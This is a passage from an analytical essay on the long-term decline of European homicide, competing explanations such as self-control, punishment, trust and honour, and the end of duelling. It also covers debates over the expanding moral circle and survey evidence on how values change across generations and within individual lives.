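In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner collected about 390 estimates of early homicide rates from more than 90 publications. One estimate uses a list made by royal judges who visited London in 1278, which recorded 145 killings over the previous 25 years. If London had 40,000 inhabitants, that is about 15 killings per 100,000 people a year. Other estimates come from trial records, inspections of bodies and lists of people whom towns had banished. Most countries began publishing national statistics in the late nineteenth century.

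The table shows killings per 100,000 people per year. An asterisk marks an average based on fewer than five estimates. The last column covers only England and Wales, the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany and Italy, and comes from *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008).

| Region | 1200s–1300s | 1500s | 1750–1799 | 1850–74 | 1950–74 | 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 23 | 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
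| Netherlands and Belgium | 47 | 25 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Scandinavia | no data | 21 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Germany and Switzerland | 37 | 11 | 8* | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Italy | 56* | 47 | 9 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Eisner thinks the fall may have begun in the fifteenth century, but considers it well documented only from the early seventeenth. Rates probably fell first in England and the Low Countries. Stockholm's rate was still 30 to 60 around 1600, but the rate for all of Sweden was 1.3 by 1754. Italy's rate fell steeply only after the mid-nineteenth century.

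Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* extends Eisner's series to 2023 with death-certificate data from the World Health Organization. Eisner's *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios* reports that rates in 2008 still ranged from about 0.5 in Norway and Austria to about 50 in Jamaica and Guatemala.

### How far to trust the figures

Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021), in *Hard numbers?*, argue that the medieval figures are too poor to establish any trend. England has no usable records between about 1350 and 1559. Where records exist, historians have tended to keep high figures and discard low ones. A widely repeated homicide rate of 110 for Oxford in the 1340s rests on four years in a town of about 6,000 people. The historian who calculated it left out two years with fewer killings, judging them incomplete. Another historian got rates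 of 20 to 65 for Nuremberg by leaving out every year with no recorded homicide. Leaving out only the years with no crime records at all gives an average of 7.5.

Population figures are just as uncertain. An older study gave the English county of Hertfordshire no more than 12,000 people in the late sixteenth century, but newer research suggests about 58,000. Using the newer figures lowers the county's homicide rate in the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6.

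Eisner replies that such errors are small beside a tenfold to fiftyfold fall, especially if they point in different directions. Early courts also missed many killers, which would hide part of the decline. Eisner's reply works well for random error, but consistently preferring higher estimates for the medieval period biases the results in one direction. Schwerhoff and colleagues themselves accept that violence fell in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in places with better records, including Stockholm, Amsterdam and London. It is therefore safer to rely on the fall since about 1600.

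*Nordic Homicide in Deep Time* (2022) makes better comparisons possible by cataloguing each killing in seventeenth-century Danish, Swedish and Finnish court records in the format criminologists use for homicides today.

Medicine also complicates the comparison, because doctors now save many people who would once have died of their wounds. About half of homicide victims in mid-nineteenth-century New York lived for more than a day, and modern hospitals could probably have saved most of those. Better care might therefore have cut deaths by half or more with no change in behaviour. But doctors could do little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, and by then most of the fall in northern Europe's homicide rates had already happened.

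### Who stopped killing

Killings by the upper classes seem to have fallen more than those by other people. Nobles made up about 4 per cent of the population of fourteenth-century Venice and committed 22 per cent of recorded assaults, though only 4 per cent of murders. Sardinia's 6,000 nobles committed 51 recorded homicides between 1767 and 1789, a rate of 37 per 100,000, about the same as the rate for the whole island. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after 1620 while poorer men kept fighting with knives. In modern Europe, serious violence is concentrated among the disadvantaged. Eisner warns that the historical evidence on class comes from a few scattered studies.

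The evidence about victims is more extensive. Women were about 7 per cent of victims when the homicide rate was around 30 per 100,000 people, and 27 per cent when it was around 3. Killings of men therefore fell from about 28 to 2.2 per 100,000 people, or by 92 per cent, while killings of women fell from about 2.1 to 0.8, or by 61 per cent. The fall was mainly in killings during fights between men in taverns and streets. It continued after 1850, when the statistics are much better. In Switzerland, the homicide risk for men in their twenties dropped by 94 per cent between 1875–84 and 1955–64.

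The sex and age of killers changed much less. Over eight centuries, women usually committed between 5 and 12 per cent of homicides, excluding the killing of infants. In four places between the late sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, people in their twenties made up roughly 35 to 45 per cent of offenders, a share similar to that in Germany in 1908.

Early eighteenth-century Stockholm was an exception, where women made up 45 per cent of those who committed murder or manslaughter. Many of these women were suicidal but believed that suicide led to eternal hell. They killed someone else, usually their own child, so that the state would execute them and they could reach heaven after a time in purgatory.

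The stable pattern of age and sex suggests that something lasting makes young men more likely to fight, whether their biology or the position most societies give them. *Nordic homicide in deep time*, a book in which Kivivuori, Rautelin and colleagues compare the seventeenth century with the present, describes revenge, jealousy and honour as stable motives. But values could have changed without altering these patterns. If everyone became ten times less willing to kill, young men would still commit the same share of killings.

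### Self-control, punishment, trust and honour

The German sociologist Norbert Elias proposed the best-known explanation for the fall in violence in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). As kings took control of armed force, nobles came to depend on favour at court instead of on their own fighters. Trade meanwhile made people depend on more strangers. Both changes rewarded people who could hold their tempers and plan ahead, and over generations restraint that others had imposed became habit. This is largely a gain in skill, since a courtier might want revenge as badly as a knight did but be better at waiting for it.

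Other explanations point to punishment, trust in government and honour. They make different predictions about who should stop killing and when.

| Explanation | What changes | Who should stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Mainly a skill | Courtiers first, then people who copy them, at home as well as in public | As courts and markets grow |
| Punishment | An incentive | Anyone the authorities can catch | As enforcement improves |
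| Trust in government | A belief | People who had relied on private revenge | When courts seem fair, even with few police |
| Waning honour | A norm or a value | Men who fight over insults | When their peers stop despising men who walk away |

Greater self-control could explain why the upper classes gave up violence early, but not why killings within the family fell much less than other killings. In thirteenth-century England, about 5 per cent of homicides were within the family, at an overall rate of 22 per 100,000 people a year. By the 1850s and 1860s the share was 55 per cent, at an overall rate of about 1. The rate of killings within the family had halved, from 1.1 to 0.55, while the rate of all others had fallen by about 98 per cent. The medieval figures are rough, but later figures show a similar pattern. Between the 1860s and 1900, the rate at which English husbands killed their wives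 stayed fairly level while other murders declined, though a general improvement in self-control should have reduced both.

Punishment did become stricter, but the geography of stricter enforcement doesn't match the geography of the decline in violence well. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honourable manslaughter", and Oechen paid a fine and went on living respectably. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, courts across continental Europe increasingly treated such killings as serious crimes. Yet some Italian cities had a policeman for every 145 to 800 people and remained violent, while England became peaceful early with little central bureaucracy. Between 1850 and 1950 homicide kept falling across Europe, even though imprisonment and executions generally declined.

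Trust may explain some of the fall in violence that enforcement cannot. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024) calls successful nation building the key to low homicide rates. The rate among New England's colonists fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to about 1 by the end of the eighteenth century. The historian Randolph Roth found that the fall coincided with growing Protestant and racial solidarity, not with stronger courts or better policing. People who expect a court to deal with a thief have less reason to attack him themselves, whatever they think of revenge. The fall was hardly a general turn against killing, since the same solidarity united the colonists in wars against Native Americans.

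Waning honour best explains which killings declined, since so many medieval fights began with an insult. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that honour waned is that men fought less. Some separate evidence comes from northern Europe, where slander and insults caused much less alarm from about the middle of the seventeenth century. But if men fought mainly because their neighbours would despise them for backing down, a change in the neighbours' attitude would be enough to stop them, even if their own values stayed the same.

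### The rise after 1960

Homicide then rose again. Eisner shows that the average rate across 14 European countries went from a low of 0.7 around 1960 to a high of 1.8 around 1992. For men aged 20 to 40 in England and Wales, the risk of being killed rose fivefold to sevenfold between the 1950s and the 1990s. Killings by strangers there increased from about 50 a year around 1970 to about 400 around 2000, while killings within families declined moderately. Medicine was also improving, so violence probably rose more than deaths did.

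The increase was small compared with the earlier fall, but it is a problem for Elias's theory, which predicts continued peace as states and markets expand. Poverty is not a convincing explanation either, because the rise began more than a decade before the economic crisis of 1973 and also occurred in Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland, where the welfare state remained intact.

Eisner attributes the fall in homicide before 1950 and the rise after 1960 to changing ideals of how to live. In the nineteenth century, people learned to value self-control, devotion to family and respectability, and the ideal of a "man of dignity" replaced the older "man of honor". From the late 1950s, he argues, young people learned to value self-expression and excitement more. This would explain why homicide rates changed together in so many countries, but Eisner acknowledges that the idea still needs rigorous testing.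 Homicide has fallen again in much of Europe since the early 1990s, including by 62 per cent in Austria between 1992 and 2003.

### How duelling ended

Duelling is a useful test because duellists made their reasons for fighting clear. Schwerhoff and colleagues discuss research suggesting that duels became more common in the eighteenth century even as the urban middle classes gave up cruder violence. A duel required plenty of self-control, since the two men arranged a time and place and then stood still under fire. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea over an accusation about his religious policy, and both deliberately missed. By the 1850s duelling had almost disappeared in Britain, and greater self-control alone is unlikely to explain why.

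Punishment did not change enough to explain the end of duelling in Britain on its own. Killing in a duel had long been murder under English law, but juries rarely convicted. The army tightened its rules in 1844, when duelling was already losing respect, and also declared that honourable men could apologise. In France and Germany, whose governments were hardly weaker than Britain's, men went on duelling until the First World War.

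In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that new moral objections did not end duelling. Churches had condemned it for centuries, and everyone could see that the better shot might be in the wrong. Even some duellists objected to it. Before his fatal duel in 1804, the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that duelling was against his religious and moral principles.

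Appiah thinks the connection between duelling and honour changed. Duels had set gentlemen apart until men of lower rank began to fight them too. The press also made duellists look ridiculous. Eventually a gentleman could keep his honour by refusing to fight. This account explains why a whole class could abandon duelling within a generation, long after its members had heard the arguments against it. Appiah thinks honour helped to end British slavery in a similar way.

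### Whether redirected honour is a new value

Suppose a gentleman values his peers' respect at 10 and the danger of a duel at −6. In 1800 he loses their respect if he refuses a challenge, so refusing scores −10, fighting scores −6, and he fights. In 1860 he loses their respect if he accepts, so fighting scores −16, refusing scores 0, and he refuses. He changes his choice only because the norm has changed, since he cares about respect and danger exactly as much as before.

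Appiah, however, thinks that honourable people care about deserving respect and not only about receiving it. A Victorian who had internalised the new standard would be ashamed to fight even a secret duel, whereas his grandfather would have been ashamed to avoid one. Each man would follow his standard even without reward or penalty, so by the definitions used here they have different values. A motive broad enough to cover both men, such as wanting "honour", is compatible with either choice.

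A British officer of 1880 who wanted only his comrades' respect would accept a challenge if he joined a German regiment that despised anyone who refused one. An officer with the new value would refuse and put up with the regiment's contempt.

The rise in violence after 1960 resembles this test in some ways. Eisner describes youth subcultures as returning to a masculine code of honour, and some young men did start fighting, though most people did not. But the men who fought in the 1960s were a generation younger than those who had kept the peace in the 1930s, and they may never have acquired their fathers' aversion to violence. Their behaviour therefore cannot show whether their fathers had valued peace for its own sake or had only followed a norm.

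## Whether moral concern has widened, and what evolved psychology allows

The New England colonists who stopped killing one another went on fighting wars against Native Americans, so peace within a group does not show that its members have come to care about anyone outside it. Many writers argue that people in general have come to care about more outsiders over the centuries. They describe this as growth in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts as mattering morally.

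The historian W. E. H. Lecky gave an early version of the idea that moral concern widens in 1869. In his account, the circle of benevolence at first includes only the family, then grows to include a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and benevolence finally affects how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up the image of the circle in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and argued that reasoning makes it grow.

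Singer accepts that concern for others began as an evolved tendency to help relatives and return favours. But people who live together have to justify themselves to each other, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. Someone who takes extra meat has to offer a reason the others could accept, such as having done more of the hunting. Once people are used to the idea that their own interests don't count for more just because they are theirs, someone can ask why their group's interests should count for more than another group's. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism* (Jetter, 2024) quotes a 2016 passage in which he grants that a fully universal view is only beginning to be accepted in ethical reasoning and is still far from accepted in practice.

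Consistency alone does not extend people's moral concern beyond their own nation. The rule "everyone should put their own nation first" applies to all nations equally, so someone can hold it without contradiction. To reject it, a person has to care about foreigners already, or think that a rule should be acceptable to the people it leaves out. It is also unclear whether reasoning, which Singer compares to an escalator, gives people new values or only shows them what their old ones required.

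### The abolition of slavery

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe how campaigners won the public over. Many people thought Africans were not rational enough to have a right to liberty, so abolitionists arranged speaking tours and paid for books in which freed slaves showed their ability to reason. They circulated detailed drawings of the conditions on slave ships and supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. All this reached far more people than it could have a century earlier, because many more could read.

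Much of the campaign against slavery worked by changing beliefs. Someone who turned against slavery after hearing a freed man lecture may have kept the same values and corrected a mistaken belief about Africans. Many opponents of emancipation also held beliefs about its consequences, predicting economic ruin or violence by freed slaves against their former masters. Other supporters of the campaign may have cared mainly about Britain's honour, as Appiah's account suggests.

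John Newton's change of mind is harder to explain with new information. He captained slave ships in the early 1750s and later wrote that he had felt no scruple about the trade at the time. In 1788 he published an attack on it. He had seen the ships' holds himself and didn't need a drawing to know what they were like, so ignorance of the suffering had not kept him in the trade. His incentives had changed, since he had left the sea and become a clergyman, and so had the opinions of people around him. His case alone cannot settle the matter.

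### Concern for animals and the number farmed

Animals cannot campaign for themselves, so any concern for them has to come from people with little to gain by it. Buchanan and Powell report a growing consensus in developed countries that cruelty wrongs the animal itself and does not merely upset onlookers. Governments there have outlawed most blood sports and restricted animal experiments, in some cases banning research on great apes. They also spend a good deal to reduce pain and fear at slaughter. Buchanan and Powell argue that voters would not bear these costs out of self-interest.

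Yet people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. According to UN Food and Agriculture Organization statistics, that is roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has not quite tripled.

People can eat more animals while caring more about them, so these figures don't prove that the concern is empty. Suppose a chicken dinner is worth 10 to a family and a bean stew 6. In 1900 chicken is a luxury, and its extra cost takes 5 off its value. The family gives the bird's suffering no weight but eats beans, because 10 − 5 is less than 6. Today the extra cost takes off only 1, and concern for the bird's suffering takes off 2. That leaves chicken at 7, so the family eats it. The number of animals eaten also rises when people switch from beef to chicken, since one cow provides as much meat as well over a hundred chickens.

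The number of animals farmed is good evidence that most people give animals' interests too little weight to change what they eat, but weak evidence about whether that weight has grown. A better measure would be how much extra people pay, when nobody is watching, for meat from animals they know to have lived well. Shoppers who wrongly believe that all farm animals live well would first have to learn that not all do.

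### What two centuries of books show

Books offer a longer record than surveys, and two studies of them reached opposite conclusions. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, studied which words appear near each other in English books from the 1830s to the 1990s. They used word embeddings, in which a program learns to predict words from their neighbours and represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

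Leach and colleagues chose 84 words for people, animals and features of the environment, such as "sister", "pauper", "enemy", "dog" and "river". For each decade they calculated:

concern score = average cosine with 18 words of concern − average cosine with 11 words of indifference

The words for concern included "care" and "sympathy", and those for indifference included "apathy" and "neglect". Family words scored highest throughout the period and words for outsiders lowest, as expected if the score measures concern. Scores rose over time, though modestly compared with the gaps between groups. The rise remained after Leach and colleagues controlled for how often each word appeared and how positively people wrote about it.

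The pattern only partly fits a widening circle of moral concern. Scores for words describing marginalised people, including "Jew", "disabled" and "unemployed", rose more than scores for words describing family and allies, and ended at about the same level as those for allies. But across all 84 words, the lowest-scoring did not gain more than the highest-scoring. Writers seem to have used warmer language about almost everything, including their own relatives.

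Jetter instead counted how often moral words appear at all, in 15 million books in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian from 1800 to 2000, treating American and British English separately. The word lists come from moral foundations theory. Words about care, harm and fairness count as universal, because they can apply to anyone, and words about loyalty and authority count as communal. Jetter's index is:

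moral universalism = percentage of universal words − percentage of communal words

The index fell in all six sets of books. These are the figures for American English:

| Share of all words | 1800–09 | 1991–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| Communal | 0.65% | 0.72% |
| Index | −0.26 | −0.39 |

Slightly more than half of this fall comes from the growth of communal words. Subtracting them makes sense only if loyalty competes with concern for everyone, which it often doesn't. But universal words also became rarer in all six sets. The index fell in fiction too, so the growth of scientific writing does not fully explain the fall. The index rose again in the later twentieth century in both kinds of English and in French and Italian. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, Jetter reports the same long decline in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books.

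Both results can be true, because a word can become rarer while its users apply it to more people. Here is an invented example, in which each sample contains a million words:

| | 1800s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of "compassion" | 100 | 60 |
| Uses close to a word for foreigners | 5 | 15 |
| Share close to a word for foreigners | 5% | 25% |

Jetter's method would show a 40 per cent fall, whereas a measure of association would show a fivefold rise. Real embeddings compare whole patterns of context, not just nearby words, but their results can differ from simple counts for the same reason.

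It is also hard to tell from word counts whom a writer had in mind. A pamphlet from 1800 demanding justice for English landowners adds as much to the universal total as one demanding it for slaves. People also write most about a moral question while they are arguing over it, so a value may be mentioned less once everyone shares it. Leach and colleagues cite earlier research which found that words associated with slavery became more common before the American Civil War and again before the civil rights movement.

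Association is therefore the better measure of who is inside the circle, but it has faults. An author who deplores the neglect of the elderly puts "elderly" next to "neglect", which lowers the score. Authors may also write sympathetically because readers now expect it. Leach and colleagues suggest that talk of concern may make it harder to express prejudice in public, in which case books would reflect a norm against expressing it. Neither method measures what people would give up for a stranger.

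Jetter also tested Singer's claim about reasoning, using words such as "because" and "effect" as a sign of it. When these words became more common, so did universal words, but communal words increased more strongly. The test is crude, since words like "because" are also common in writing unrelated to morality, such as chemistry textbooks. Still, we would expect this result if people can reason just as well in defence of putting their own nation first.

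### Buchanan and Powell's argument

Even if concern has widened, evolution may limit how far it can go. Evolutionary conservatives, as their critics call them, argue that natural selection made people care about their own group because such groups beat their rivals, and that concern for everyone will therefore always be fragile. Buchanan and Powell reply with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

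1. On the standard evolutionary account, morality spread because it helped groups to cooperate and to compete with other groups. It should favour those who are able to help the group or harm it.
2. Many people now also give moral weight to those who can do neither, such as animals and people with severe disabilities, and hold that every human being has certain rights.
3. They act on these views. Governments pay to enforce them, and individuals give money to strangers abroad.
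4. The standard account cannot explain this. Early groups that refused to exploit animals would have lost meat, hides and labour.
5. So evolution did not fix people's minds on excluding outsiders. It left them able to develop either way, depending on their surroundings.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a reason to reject the fourth step. He argues that in a connected world the poor and oppressed can retaliate, so it is prudent to extend moral concern to them. Buchanan and Powell reply that exploited people often cannot cause their exploiters enough trouble to make such concern prudent, and that chickens never can. Their point about animals is convincing, though the farming figures show that most people have so far given up little for animals.

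The fifth step needs more support, because an exception to a rule doesn't reveal what the true rule is. Buchanan and Powell use the water flea as a model. Some species grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it only where needed is better than always or never having it. Buchanan and Powell propose that people likewise develop hostile and narrow moralities when they detect signs that outsiders are dangerous, such as raids, competition for scarce food or unfamiliar diseases. Where such signs are absent, people would only lose trade, marriage partners and allies by being hostile. They suggest thinking of the mechanism as a dial rather than a switch, because moralities can be more or less inclusive.

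They conclude that inclusive morality is a "luxury good" that spreads widely only where people are safe and prosperous, and that it can shrink again if danger returns or enough people believe it has. They think safety is not enough, and that people also need things like markets, literacy, free expression and the habit of examining their own rules.

Several kinds of evidence fit the view that people are more hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened. Prejudice tends to be stronger where infectious disease is common and during severe economic downturns. Henrich found that people in societies that traded more made fairer offers in economic games. Early humans also traded over long distances and married into other groups, which would have been difficult if they had met every stranger with hostility. But places with much disease are also poorer and have weaker governments, which could explain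 the prejudice there, and the fairer offers could come from learned rules without any threat mechanism.

Religious vegetarians are an awkward case because Jains, Hindus and Buddhists refused to eat animals long before modern abundance. Buchanan and Powell respond that these people may be avoiding meat to escape the cycle of rebirth, not for the animals' sake. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves open why a religion would have held that killing an animal harms the killer's next life.

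In his review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard finds the main thesis highly plausible and stresses that what matters is how harsh people think conditions are. He notes that demagogues can therefore narrow a society's concern by persuading people that they are in danger. Relying on perceived harshness makes the theory more realistic but also easier to defend against contrary evidence. If a rich and peaceful country turns on a minority, a defender can say that its people must have felt threatened, unless researchers have measured that feeling separately.

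### Whether the theory concedes too much

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues that Buchanan and Powell concede most of the conservatives' case. Wider moral concern would do the most good in places with poverty and ethnic violence, but on the luxury-good theory, people there cannot develop it. It can flourish only where there is already the peace it was supposed to bring.

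This is a serious practical objection, but it leaves an important difference between the two views. Conservatives expect human psychology to stop the circle from growing much further anywhere, including in rich and safe countries. Buchanan and Powell think it could keep growing there, and Sauer accepts that strictly speaking the conservative view seems false. His own remedy is to stop relying on people's sympathies. Well-designed institutions can get strangers to cooperate whatever they feel. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of markets, which connect people all over the world who often act from selfish motives. Sauer also thinks that reducing people's disgust at a despised group may work better than increasing their empathy. Redesigning institutions would change incentives and could leave values as they are, but reducing disgust would change a value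 if disgust makes people want to shun a group for its own sake.

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, argue that when outsiders stop seeming dangerous, people gain a self-interested reason to trade with them but no reason to care about those who have nothing to offer. Buchanan and Powell admit that safety does not automatically bring deeper concern. Persson and Savulescu reply that the problem is worse, because Buchanan and Powell also describe altruism and the exclusion of outsiders as inseparable. If they were, full inclusion would be impossible.

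Persson and Savulescu themselves think moral concern can widen further. They argue that conflict between groups may have been necessary for altruism to evolve without being necessary for it to continue. Altruism can spread to outsiders through useful cooperation, and then further when people deliberately imagine what others feel and reason about which differences matter. They suspect many people would also need biomedical help, such as drugs that increase sympathy. They doubt that institutions can widen concern enough by rewarding cooperation, since nobody can cooperate with people who will be born in two hundred years.

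They are also sceptical about how much has changed already. The American West turned from a lawless frontier into a settled society within about a century, and they find it hard to believe that its people's morals changed fundamentally in that time. This is a fair warning against inferring values from behaviour, but it does not show that values stayed the same, because a century is long enough for several generations of children to grow up with different ones.

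Buchanan and Powell's book does describe a capacity that could extend moral concern beyond useful partners. They call it "open-ended normativity", the capacity to notice the rules one is following, criticise them and change them, and they give it a large role in the success of abolition. It resembles Singer's escalator and has a similar weakness. Gibbard points out that people can also revise their rules for the worse, and that the theory does not yet explain why some moral thoughts convince people and others do not.

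The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees that moral thinking is too flexible for the conservative argument to succeed, but gives a different account of how that flexibility evolved in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*. Its origin affects how we should expect people to respond to danger. If people have a mechanism that detects threats, danger should narrow their concern almost everywhere. If their flexibility came instead from, say, a general ability to learn local rules, a community could stay welcoming through hard times because it taught its children to be. Sterelny also objects that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against people who think that obligations arise from particular relationships. Those people might see treating a stranger's child like one's own as a failure rather than an advance. Buchanan and Powell (2019) answer Sterelny and other critics in *Reply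 to Comments*, where they accept some of the criticisms but maintain that none undermines their core thesis.

### Whether a conditional response changes values

The dial need not leave human values fixed, even though everyone inherits the same mechanism and only its setting varies. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in their review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, liken the book's theory to Tooby and Cosmides's idea of evoked culture. Evoked culture can include new values, such as a wartime desire for revenge.

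The dial changes values only if a threat makes people care less about others, rather than just more afraid of them. Suppose an epidemic breaks out abroad and a woman refuses to let a foreign family into her house. She may care about them as much as ever but be afraid of infection. Now suppose she can send money anonymously to a sick child in their country, at no risk to herself. She is as rich as before and believes the money would do as much good. If she gives less than she would have given before the epidemic, she has come to care less about the child. By the definition used here, her values have changed, even if they change back when the epidemic ends.

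How long such a change lasts is also uncertain. A water flea that has grown armour keeps it even if the predators leave, and Persson and Savulescu think this makes it a misleading model. They expect human hostility to lie dormant in safe times, ready to return. If they are right, someone who grew up in a war and moved to a peaceful country should become about as generous to outsiders as the people there, whereas a strict reading of the flea comparison implies that the person would stay guarded for life. Buchanan and Powell say that nobody knows exactly how signs of danger shape moral development. Researchers could learn something about this by comparing how much refugees who left the same war at different ages give anonymously to people who could never harm or repay them.

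Danger alone cannot fully explain whom people include in their moral concern, or when. British merchants shipped slaves on an enormous scale in the eighteenth century, while the country was growing richer. The national campaign against the trade began in 1787, in peacetime. When Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, Britain was in the middle of a long war with France and had recently feared invasion. If concern depended only on danger, concern for outsiders should have been shrinking. Buchanan and Powell could answer that the threat came from the French and not from Africans. Still, the British were no safer in 1807 than in 1787, and they had spent the intervening twenty years reading and hearing about the slave trade.

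## How values are passed on: upbringing, persuasion and the written word

Many of the adults who saw Britain ban the slave trade had been children, or not yet born, when the campaign against it began twenty years earlier. They may have grown up thinking the trade was wrong, while some of their elders may have changed their minds after reading the campaign's pamphlets. If culture changes values, it could do so through upbringing or by persuading adults. A society that can change values only through upbringing will change slowly, because older people will keep their views until they die.

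### How an average moves while no adult changes

In a hypothetical society, people settle in youth how much weight they give to an animal's suffering, on a scale from 0 to 10, and never revise it. The adults fall into three age groups of equal size. Every twenty years the oldest group dies and a new one comes of age.

| Year | Ages 20–39 | Ages 40–59 | Ages 60–79 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
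| 1960 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 2000 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 2040 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The average rises from 3 to 8, even though someone who scored 4 in 1960 still scores 4 in 2000. It keeps rising for forty years after 2000, although people who come of age later score the same as the young people of that year. Sociologists call this generational replacement, or cohort replacement.

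Something similar seems to have happened to American opinion on interracial marriage. In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against it. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, attributes about 85 per cent of the change to generational replacement.

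In 2016 Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo compared two sources of change in answers to a wide range of the survey's questions. One was differences between people born at different times, and the other was shifts that affected everyone in the same year. Differences by birth year generally mattered more. Such estimates always rest on an assumption, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. If older people are more conservative, for example, they may have become so with age or been so since youth, and a single survey cannot show which.

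Novelists show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. The author's year of birth accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation that time could explain, and the year of publication accounted for the rest. Authors changed how they wrote during their careers, but much less as they got older.

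### Asking the same people three times

Surveys that question different people each year cannot show whether any individual changed. Panel surveys can, because they return to the same people. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used them to compare two models of how adults arrive at an answer:

- **Active updating:** answer now = previous answer + new influences
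- **Settled dispositions:** answer now = fixed baseline + temporary influences

Both models allow people's answers to change from year to year. Under active updating, a change lasts until something else moves the person again, whereas under settled dispositions the person tends to drift back to a baseline. Telling the models apart therefore takes at least three interviews. If someone switches from "no" to "yes" between the first and second, active updating predicts another "yes" at the third. Under settled dispositions, the first two answers predict the third equally well.

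One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people as the evidence of lasting change. The true number may be nearer 37, which is less than 2 per cent of the sample, because 37 people who changed for good plus half of the other 220 also makes 147.

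Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from 2006 to 2014, with each person answering three times over four years. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of active updating. Lasting change involved less than 1 per cent of people on most of the 183 questions, and no more than 5 per cent on any of them. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysing each question separately in each group of respondents. Settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71 per cent of these cases and active updating in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive.

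In this test, careless or confused answers look the same as wavering, so they make people seem more settled than they are. The 2020 method would also miss any moral change that shifted everyone's views equally at the same time.

Opinions about gay rights were the clearest exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject changed lastingly during a period when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Adults can evidently revise a moral view, but they may seldom have reason to. When Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey asked 2,117 American adults how often they discussed the issues behind 88 of the survey's questions, most said they discussed most of them less than once or twice a year. East Germans had more reason to reconsider after reunification, and most of the early change among them came from individuals revising their views.

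### Small changes over longer periods

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries and found that adults change persistently on many of the 428 measures he examined, but the changes were small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put Lersch's average at about 0.07 of a standard deviation per decade. Someone who kept drifting in one direction at that rate for fifty years would move by about a third of a standard deviation.

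Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much adults change rather than ask whether they do. They analysed 609 questions and set aside random fluctuation. For the typical question, people changing during the study accounted for 9.4 per cent of the remaining variation, and differences present at the start accounted for the rest. Those initial differences cannot all be attributed to childhood, because they include the effects of adult life before the study. For someone who joined a panel at 50, that means three decades of adult experience.

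Major events in adult life seem to matter less than one might expect. Keskintürk (2024) found that six changes in people's family and working lives had no substantive effect on their political views. Whether a public event has a lasting effect may depend on a person's age. After the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed, white Democrats and independents came to view the police much less favourably. Keskintürk's working paper *Generational Imprinting* (2025) found that this change lasted among younger people but faded among older ones.

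All these surveys mostly measure things other than values in the sense used here. Confidence in banks is mostly a belief, and support for a spending programme is usually a view about means. Some questions come closer, such as whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, and adults' answers to that question did show some lasting change. But a person's answer could also change because they have come to believe that employers now want independent workers.

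### New textbooks in China

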